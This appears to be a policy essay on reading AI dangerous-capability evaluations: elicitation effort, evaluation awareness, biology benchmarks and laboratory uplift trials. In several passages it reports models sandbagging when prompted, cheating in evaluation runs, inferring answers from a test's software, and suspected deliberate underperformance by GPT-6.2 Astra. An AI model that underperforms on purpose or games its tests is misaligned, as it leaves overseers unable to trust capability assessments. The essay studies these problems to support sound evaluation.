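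A reviewer cannot correct for poor elicitation by adding a standard amount to a score, because the size of the error varies. Better elicitation raised scores enormously where the model had lacked something obvious, and hardly at all where competent people had already worked on the set-up. A reviewer can instead ask how the score changed as the budget grew. If it stayed flat over a tenfold increase, and a second team with a different scaffold got about the same result, the model's failure deserves much more weight than a single score from a single set-up. If the score was still rising when the evaluators stopped, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

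### What published studies and developers disclose

Academic studies tend to test old models, which matters when someone cites a model's poor results as a reason to doubt that AI is dangerous. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026; posted in May, revised in September) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Where possible, it compared the model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

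The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers didn't give a test date, so the audit had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose model had a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The studies' methods were often as unclear as their dates. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot say how many results would change, and their audit does not cover developers' own dangerous-capability evaluations. Still, a paper reporting that "AI" failed at a task is weak evidence for ruling out that ability in a current model.

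Developers test their own latest models, so the models' age isn't a problem, but they differ in how much they disclose about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the reports on eight companies' leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their techniques. Google, for example, allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI mentioned custom training and scaffolds but did not specify which evaluations used them, so a reader can't tell how hard it pushed the model on any one test. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mentioned no elicitation techniques in their reports. They may have used some, but an outsider has no reason to assume so.

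Company policies vary just as much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on whether the company justified its elicitation as thorough enough to match real attackers. OpenAI got 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft got 75%, and five companies got zero.

These scores rate what developers promise, and their practice can fall short. The clearest example on record is Anthropic's 2024 review, which found that some of its tests had lacked techniques as basic as best-of-N. Anthropic had already noted the omissions in an internal report on the model's capabilities, and it said it would now track such gaps systematically. An auditor should ask for that internal record, because a developer is likely to be franker there than in a system card.

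### Models that notice a test

All of these techniques work best if the model is trying. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, for example by acting more cautiously or doing worse than it could.

In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so unprompted. That finding is a year old, and models are now considerably more capable.

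Giving a model more attempts does not reveal its abilities if it holds back on all of them. A model can easily fail on purpose at a task it could do, but it cannot break into a practice system unless it has the ability. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but has little effect on claims that it has one.

Evaluators can look for signs of it in the reasoning a model writes out as it works. When METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk, it relied on an analysis of that reasoning, the test results, and what OpenAI had told it about the model's training and elicitation. This is better than relying on scores alone, but it requires trusting the developer's word and assumes that the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behavior.

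Models can also fail to recognize an evaluation. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, GPT-5 often ended a fully automated run by offering further help to a nonexistent user, which METR took as a sign that it didn't realize it was in an evaluation. So developers should report what they found about whether each model recognizes evaluations, and how they checked.

### Which way the error runs

The critics are right that evaluators under-elicit models, sometimes badly, and that outsiders often cannot tell. But this mostly leads evaluators to underestimate the model, since a better prompt or a larger budget rarely produces an ability that the model doesn't have.

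There are exceptions, where a flaw makes a model look more capable than it is and can cause a false alarm. The unintended shortcut in Meta's benchmark inflated Naptime's scores. Models sometimes cheat, and METR scans its runs for cheating. If an evaluator tries 40 set-ups and reports only the best result, that result may be due to luck. Each problem has an ordinary remedy, such as reading the transcripts or repeating the best set-up on new tasks.

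Otherwise, poor elicitation undermines reassuring results but not alarming ones. A developer that drops a test because its elicitation was weak is right to stop citing the low scores, but it also loses the chance of a high score, which would still have been evidence of a dangerous capability.

The obvious remedy is to push the model harder, which is cheap for some tests. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. At that average, running a suite of 71 hacking challenges five times each would cost about $3,550. Skilled staff cost far more, and each doubling of the budget raised success by roughly the same amount, so the last few points are expensive. These costs are a reason to concentrate the effort on the tests that a decision depends on.

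Developers can fairly reply that extensive elicitation may overstate what a realistic misuser could do. AISI itself notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. An amateur with a chatbot account will not spend five weeks on a scaffold, and may struggle to get much out of the model. That person also cannot use a helpful-only version that exists only inside the company. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, elicitation should match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

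A developer may fairly point out that a success with 50 million tokens, no refusals and a signal for every correct answer shows that the ability exists, but not that an amateur can use it. Still, the money and work required may offer little protection. Ten dollars is not much, and prices keep falling. The five weeks of work need doing only once, because whoever builds a good scaffold can give it away. Anyone who could write the prompt could have used the off-the-shelf tool that solved 19 of 20 challenges in Palisade's competition.

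The reply doesn't favor running fewer tests either. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at both low and high token budgets matter, because low budgets are relevant to misusers with few resources and high budgets to those with many. If a developer reports scores at, say, 1 million, 10 million and 50 million tokens, readers can find the score relevant to the attacker they are worried about. If it tests only at the lowest budget, its results cover amateurs but can't rule out dangerous misuse by anyone better equipped.

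## Check whether biology benchmarks stand for real laboratory ability

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Critics of biology benchmarks usually worry that scores overstate ability, because they think a model can beat professional virologists on a written test and still be of little use to someone trying to do the experiment. The common benchmarks differ a great deal, so a reviewer has to know what each one tests to judge that complaint.

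### What the questions ask

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. A model that guessed blindly would be right about 6% of the time on a question with four statements and about 0.1% of the time on one with ten, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options and one right answer.

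Virologists wrote the questions and tried to make them practical and impossible to look up. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1% when SecureBio tested them on questions from their own sub-fields and let them use the internet.

LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, is a broad set of multiple-choice questions on everyday research tasks, such as reading figures and working with genetic sequences. For one part, ProtocolQA, the question writers put an error into a published protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment), describe the failed result, and ask how to fix the procedure.

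The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in fields including biology and chemistry. Its designers wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" such knowledge, so they had less reason to imitate laboratory work.

### Which benchmarks say most about risk

The research group Epoch AI examined eight companies' biology evaluations in mid-2025 and found that developers reported these three benchmarks most often. According to its report, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks make up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

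Epoch AI judged VCT much more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, mainly because it tests practical tacit knowledge about animal viruses. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general, and WMDP often reads like a science quiz. Another problem is that ProtocolQA's errors are artificial and appear in protocols whose correct versions are public. Someone with bad intentions could look up the correct version, so it is unclear what a model's skill at finding the error would add.

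This last point applies to low scores as well as high ones. If attackers don't need to find planted errors, a model may fail ProtocolQA and still help them.

### Written answers and laboratory work

Critics often single out the multiple-choice format, and OpenAI's tests give some idea of how much it matters. OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model has to write a short answer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that LAB-Bench was largely saturated, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, still scored below strong human experts on the rewritten questions. Open answers are not always harder, though. Epoch AI notes that models do better on VCT when they write a free answer than when they must pick out every true statement.

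OpenAI also built two tests of tacit knowledge from unpublished material. The first, created with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions whose answers are obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. For the second, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used and devised three realistic mistakes for each. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on all four tests that OpenAI uses for its "High" threshold, which concerns whether a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

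| Test | Expert level OpenAI compares with | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, open answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The expert level is roughly the 80th percentile, except in the third row, where OpenAI used the most common expert answer to each question. On that test, whether the model beats the expert level depends on how refusals are counted. The model got 38 of 60 questions right, which is well below the expert level. OpenAI counted another 16 as correct because the model had refused or given only a cautious partial answer, and this puts the model above the expert level. Leaving those 16 out gives a score of about 86%, which is also above it.

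The scores are also odd, because the model did better than strong experts at finding subtle mistakes in private protocols but worse than them at finding glaring mistakes in well-known ones. If both tests measured a general skill at rescuing failed experiments, we would expect the results to agree more. Reviewers should therefore be wary of describing any of these scores as "laboratory ability."

A larger difference is that each question asks for one answer, while laboratory work takes weeks and most decisions depend on how earlier steps turned out. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested such decisions with 20 tasks from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. (This benchmark, from the company Gamow Labs, is unrelated to LAB-Bench.) An AI agent received everything the laboratory knew at some point in a project and had to commit to the next step. Biologists had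 checked each task, and the marking scheme was a list of 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. This is fairly good evidence for the critics, since GPT-6 Astra far outscores virologists on VCT. The evidence is limited because each agent had one run per task, and a laboratory's actual decision may not have been the only sensible one. Reilly and colleagues also found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. A user with some training might be able to supply that hint, though a novice probably could not.

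OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, acknowledges that many existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI built a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data to cover these everyday conditions.

Even a perfect written test would leave out the physical part of the work. Skeptics of AI-enabled bioweapons emphasize manual skill, which takes practice, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to arrange without attracting notice. Epoch AI agrees that existing evaluations barely test either, but suspects that skeptics exaggerate the obstacle of manual skill, because expert virologists don't usually treat it as more important than the other bottlenecks. Quite a lot of people also already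 have access to a laboratory.

### When the models passed the experts

In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most of the public biology benchmarks that Epoch AI plotted. By mid-2025 they were close to perfect scores on most of them. VCT stayed difficult for longer, but in April 2025 its designers reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. They also reported that o3 had outperformed 94% of the 36 expert virologists, or all but about two, on questions in their own specialties.

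Other developers' models soon followed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that Claude went from below expert level on VCT to comfortably above it within a year. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a model before its release and found that it exceeded all the expert scores on its question benchmarks.

The newest scores are in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored about 61% on VCT, three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on a new version of VCT that SecureBio designed to be harder to solve by shortcuts, which suggests that the high score isn't mainly due to exploiting the test's format. These figures leave out questions the model refused. The model improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse than its predecessor on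 tests of molecular biology and highly specialized biology.

Comparisons across developers need more care because developers use different versions of VCT. Grok 4's score of 60% to 71% in August 2025 looks as good as GPT-6.2 Astra's more than a year later, but xAI had left out the questions with images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also covers only the 107 text questions out of 279, and warns against treating the result as a score on the full test. OpenAI's VCT set has 322 questions. A reviewer comparing two models' capabilities should ask for both scores on the same version, with refusals treated the same way.

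### What a high score is worth

Anthropic and Epoch AI disagreed about whether VCT was saturated because they had different uses of the test in mind. Anthropic called it saturated in 2025 because Claude Opus 4 had passed the expert level. Epoch AI thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. VCT can still tell models apart, as GPT-6.2 Astra's three-point gain illustrates. But it could no longer rule out dangerous capability once models passed the experts, long before any model came near 100%.

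Suppose that every model able to help a novice in the laboratory passes a benchmark, and that half of the models unable to help also pass. If a reviewer starts with a 50% estimate that a model can help, a failure should rule out that ability, which favors the developer, and a pass should raise the estimate to 67%. Now suppose that models improve until all of them pass, whether or not they can help. A pass then leaves the estimate at 50%. The benchmark no longer supports the rule-out claim, because no model fails it, and it never became good evidence for a rule-in claim.

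Epoch AI likewise argued, without giving numbers, that poor results on these benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that good results are highly ambiguous. It gave somewhat more weight to a high score on VCT than on the other benchmarks because VCT's questions are so hard and practical, but it remained skeptical of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test. Anthropic similarly said of its own models that a developer needs to know more than how well a model does on a quiz, and it was then helping to pay for a larger trial in a real laboratory.

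Developers have acted on these scores anyway, with good reason. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, and it later did the same for Mythos 5.1. Epoch AI thought that the Opus 4 evaluations were not strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but still considered Anthropic's decision largely justified. Those two judgments are consistent because losing the evidence of safety was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI reasoned similarly about GPT-6 Astra. It treated the model as having reached the High threshold as a precaution, because three of the four scores were above the expert level, and added that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

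### Replacing the tests that no longer work

OpenAI is considering retiring the Gryphon questions and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated. In September 2026 it retired two tests for its higher "Critical" threshold because of problems with their validity. That threshold covers helping experts with new threats and work that a model completes without human intervention.

In one test, the model had to find which of five similar candidate proteins binds to a target. OpenAI did not tell the model that only one would bind, but staff who read the transcripts found that some earlier versions of GPT-6 Astra had inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software. The version OpenAI reported scored 0% regardless. The other test asked for DNA sequences and used a second AI system to predict how well they would work. A rising score might therefore have meant only that the model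 was learning to imitate the second system's mistakes.

OpenAI replaced the pair with three tests scored against unpublished laboratory measurements, so GPT-6 Astra could not have memorized the answers. In one test, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. It scored 0.40, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60, on a scale where a perfect prediction would earn 1. It also fell short of the thresholds on the other two tests. OpenAI admits that it found the thresholds hard to set.

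OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) adds tests that are closer to research than to an exam. Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

**Bio-Probe** tests whether a model can predict experimental results. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about each experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A model that does this well could save a researcher much wasted work, but the test doesn't measure whether it can think of a hypothesis, design an experiment or carry one out. The test is also very small. If a model made one yes-or-no forecast for each result and got 15 of the 21 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%, so it might be no better than a coin toss.

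**EUREKA-Bench** tests whether a model can invent and program new prediction methods in computational biology, for instance to predict protein stability. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy on results the model has not seen and grades the method's novelty separately. OpenAI regards scientific creativity as a possible route to threats that are hard to foresee. All of the work takes place on a computer, so the score doesn't measure whether the model could turn a prediction into a physical result. Novelty is also harder to grade than accuracy, and a new method can be useless to an attacker who already has one that works.

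The third test, by Sequitur Research, comes closest to answering the objection about weeks of work. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on whether it had succeeded, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model planned the experiment, operated the instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, and nobody steered it once a run had started. But a simulation includes only the kinds of failure that its designers thought of. This one also assumed an advanced, well-funded facility, which few of the amateurs in most threat scenarios would have. OpenAI has not decided what result would be concerning, so for now no score on this test could trigger a safeguard.

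OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without biological safeguards would come up with ideas for new threats. They reported that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation." The experts kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate unskilled users, so the result is reassuring about those users but provides little evidence of what a specialist could get out of the model.

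OpenAI again rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, not Critical, in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, observed that scores fell a little on the High tests but rose slightly on the Critical tests, and worried that the model might be deliberately underperforming. He doubted that it deserved the Critical rating but was not sure.

### How far the critique goes

The critics are right about the main point. VCT measures knowledge that would be useful in a laboratory, but no score on it shows that a novice with the model could do the work. High scores on biology benchmarks may therefore overstate the practical danger.

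Nobody has measured this error or the one from weak elicitation well enough to know whether they cancel out. Weak elicitation distorts the measurement of what the model knows. The proxy problem arises afterward, when someone infers from that knowledge what a person could do with it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% may be too low as a measure of its knowledge of virology and still be much too high as a guide to how well a beginner would do with its help.

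A developer can fairly use the critique to resist a rule-in claim, for example if a regulator cites a VCT score as proof that a model enables bioterrorism. But the critique does not help a developer that wants to call its model safe. That developer needs to show that the model fails at something an attacker must be able to do, and discarding a benchmark that the model passes does not show this. The developer also cannot rely on ProtocolQA, the one test in OpenAI's set that GPT-6 Astra did not pass, because the test's planted errors are the ones an attacker could most easily avoid.

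A developer that retires a saturated benchmark loses little beyond a way to compare its models, because the benchmark could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI set a reasonable precedent with its two flawed tests. It explained what was wrong with them, published the final scores, and introduced the replacements in the same system card.

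## Check the design of uplift studies

High benchmark scores don't show whether a beginner with a model could do laboratory work. An uplift study can test this directly. The largest such trial found no statistically significant difference between participants with and without a model. Someone who wants fewer of these studies could cite that result as proof that the models did not help, or as a sign that the method is too insensitive to be worth the trouble. To judge either claim, a reviewer needs to know how small an effect the trial could have detected, which they can calculate from the published numbers.

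### What to check in the design

An uplift study measures what a model adds for the people who took part, so a reviewer should find out who they were. A novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer, while an expert may already know what the model could tell them. The comparison group should have everything an attacker would have without the model, including the internet, but researchers must now block the AI summaries that search engines show with their results. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model does better alone than with a person in charge, the person is limiting its performance, and a more skilled user could get more out of it.

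An uplift study may measure a written plan, graded by experts, or a physical result, such as a dish of living cells. Plans are cheaper to test, but a convincing plan can still fail in the laboratory. If the study ends before most participants could have finished, nearly everyone in both groups fails, and we learn little from comparing them.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to decide on the smallest uplift that would worry them and then recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. Researchers in many fields settle for 80%, but the higher figure makes sense here because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm.

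In a pre-registered study, researchers commit to a main outcome before they see the data, so they cannot pick whichever result suits them afterward. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, but the people who grade their work don't have to know, and blinding them keeps their expectations from affecting the scores. A reviewer should also note which models the participants used and whether the safeguards were on.

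### Early trials of written plans

RAND, an American research organization, published one of the first uplift studies in January 2024. It asked 36 people, a mix of experts, students and novices, to plan a biological attack in small teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. The models were public versions with their safeguards on, so refusals hindered the participants. Each team produced only one plan, so the sample was also smaller than 36.

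OpenAI published its own study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students the same month. It avoided much of the problem with refusals by supplying a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. On a 10-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

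But OpenAI could hardly have detected gains of that size. If half of the experts had the model, the study compared two groups of 25. A comparison that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.7 standard deviations. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the smallest gain OpenAI could reliably have detected was 1.4 points, which is larger than any gain it observed.

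Anthropic ran small trials in 2025. In the first, novices planned somewhat better with Claude, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A later trial found a larger gain, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task as those with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for samples as small as 8 to 10 people (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Samples that small weaken positive results too, because only a very large gap can reach statistical significance with so few people, and the gaps that do are often overestimates.

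Vaccaro and colleagues also complain that some of the developers' studies lacked control groups, and that the studies differed too much in method to be compared. All of these trials ended in written work, so none could show whether a participant would have succeeded in the lab.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use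 only the internet. Everyone worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

The work used harmless materials to imitate the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring an amount of RNA. Participants had goals and an equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to request.

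The design was strong. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and couriers mixed the samples from both groups so that the assessors could not tell whose work they were judging. After the trial, the team lowered the standard for virus production and replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts, but it made both changes before learning who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped pay for the trial and was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

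Four people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five without them. The table combines these figures with the results for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
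| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

For the main outcome, P = 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, the group with models would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

Growing cells showed the clearest sign of a benefit. People with models succeeded about six days sooner, and the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, and the team didn't adjust for testing several tasks.

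Hong and colleagues also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one of assembling DNA. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few strong participants can raise the figures for a whole series of steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the team also devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models raised success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that models helped at least a little.

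### What the trial could have detected

Suppose models really had doubled the success rate on the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With 76 people in each group, we would expect about 5 successes without models and 10 with them, but chance affects both numbers. If both groups shared the average rate of 9.9%, the gap between their success rates would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.099 × 0.901 / 76), or about 4.8 percentage points. To be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the observed gap must exceed 1.645 standard errors, or about 8 points. Because the true gap is only 6.6 points, the observed gap would be significant only about 39% of the time.

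The next table repeats the calculation for other effects. The last column gives the number of people each group would need to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| True effect of models | Success with models | Chance of detection, 76 per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 9.9% | 18% | about 860 |
| 2-fold | 13.2% | 39% | about 250 |
| 3-fold | 19.8% | 78% | about 80 |
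| 5-fold | 33% | over 99% | under 30 |

These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough when successes are this rare, but Hong and colleagues' own calculation gives similar results, with 36% power for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Odds are the number of successes per failure, so they grow faster than the success rate. At this baseline, an odds ratio of 3 means the success rate rises from 6.6% to about 17%, or roughly 2.65-fold.

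The trial looked large enough when the team planned it. Based on pilot simulations, the team expected 18.8% of people to succeed without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have given it a 90% chance of detecting that difference. This increase of about 2.15-fold is close to the doubling in the example, but the team expected the internet group's success rate to be almost three times what it turned out to be. Active Site points out that when only a handful of people succeed in either group, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

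Critics are therefore right that the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling. But it would almost certainly have detected a fivefold rise, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest uplift of safety concern.

### What forecasters had expected

During the trial, 77 people predicted its outcome in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median predictions were 12% success without models and 27% with them. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The 30 biosecurity experts were in between, and the 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

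The trial is much stronger evidence against the predicted 27% success rate with models than against the predicted ratio of success rates with and without them. Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the true rate, far below 27%. But the predicted rise from 12% to 27% is 2.25-fold, which is within the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio on the core tasks. The forecasters could have been about right on how much models multiply a novice's chances while greatly overestimating those chances without models.

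The virologists' forecast shows the difference. They predicted only a 1.3-fold gain, close to the trial's pooled estimate, but expected almost a third of novices to succeed without AI. Luca Righetti of METR, who worked on the trial, considers measuring novices' ability without AI one of its main contributions, because experts had disagreed about it so much.

Learning the results changed forecasters' estimates of the danger only a little. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial with success rates of 5% without models and 25% with them, the median rose to 0.7%.

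### Larger gains on a computer

In February 2026, the same month that Hong and colleagues reported their result, Zhang and colleagues published a very different result. Their participants were also novices, but they did all of the work on a computer. The study covered eight sets of biology tasks, including VCT, and people could spend up to 13 hours on the longest ones. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, ahead of the expert virologists' 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, models raised the score from 10.4% to 41.3%.

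In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices' overall adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% without models to a little over 17% with them, which is about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article from September, repeats the figure.

The study has other weaknesses that are easy to miss. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and they alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did the long coding tasks, typically one each. A few participants found some of the questions online. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, calls both randomized trials, but that label doesn't fit the ten-person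 part because alternating is not random assignment.

Even so, the gains are too large and too consistent to dismiss, and they are compatible with the laboratory result. The difference can't be due to the models, because both studies offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. A more likely reason is that someone taking a written test can submit a model's answer unchanged. The score then reflects the model's knowledge, and the person's involvement may even lower the score. On a test of molecular biology, for instance, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. In a laboratory, a person has to understand the model's answer, find the right materials and carry out the instructions, possibly over several days.

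The laboratory trial also required success at three tasks in a row, whereas a written test gives credit for each question separately. An advantage in growing cells made little difference to the trial's main outcome, because most people in both groups failed to assemble DNA.

The strength of the comparison group matters as well. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from models on one long virology task, on which people scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key research paper, so the model had little left to add. Internet access may have helped the control group in the laboratory study in a similar way. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. The internet is probably much more useful for learning to handle a pipette than for answering VCT questions, whose answers are hard to look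 up.

### Were novices the wrong people to test?

One objection to the Active Site trial is that it studied people who were never likely to succeed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Past attackers were often well educated. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science. If experts benefit first, policymakers who wait for evidence of novice uplift will act too late.

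The limited evidence on experts fits this. In OpenAI's 2024 study, accuracy improved more than three times as much for experts as for students, although neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates for its work on Claude Mythos Preview. Plans they wrote with models earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for plans written with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. None of the plans was fully workable. Both studies graded written work, so they have the same weakness as other tests on paper.

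Novices are still worth studying because there are so many of them. If the wish to cause mass harm is as rare among biologists as among everyone else, very few of the people who have it are biologists.

The right participants for a study depend on the decision it has to inform. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could help people with basic technical training, and the Active Site participants match that description fairly well. Its higher threshold covers models that could replace world-leading specialists. A trial of undergraduates provides almost no evidence about whether a model could do that, whatever the result.

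Studies of experts are harder to run. METR's Righetti notes that experts are hard to recruit and that success at original research is hard to define. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do, so random assignment can easily put the better scientists in one group. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert do one task with the model and a matched task without it, in random order, and comparing each expert's two results.

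### Better models and better users

The models in the trial are now about a year and a half old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND examined how much of the result was due to the models themselves. They read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, which they could do entirely on a computer.

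The trial had recorded 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right pieces, and 12 of them finished the task. But according to the notebooks, many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that made hands-on skill seem to be the obstacle.

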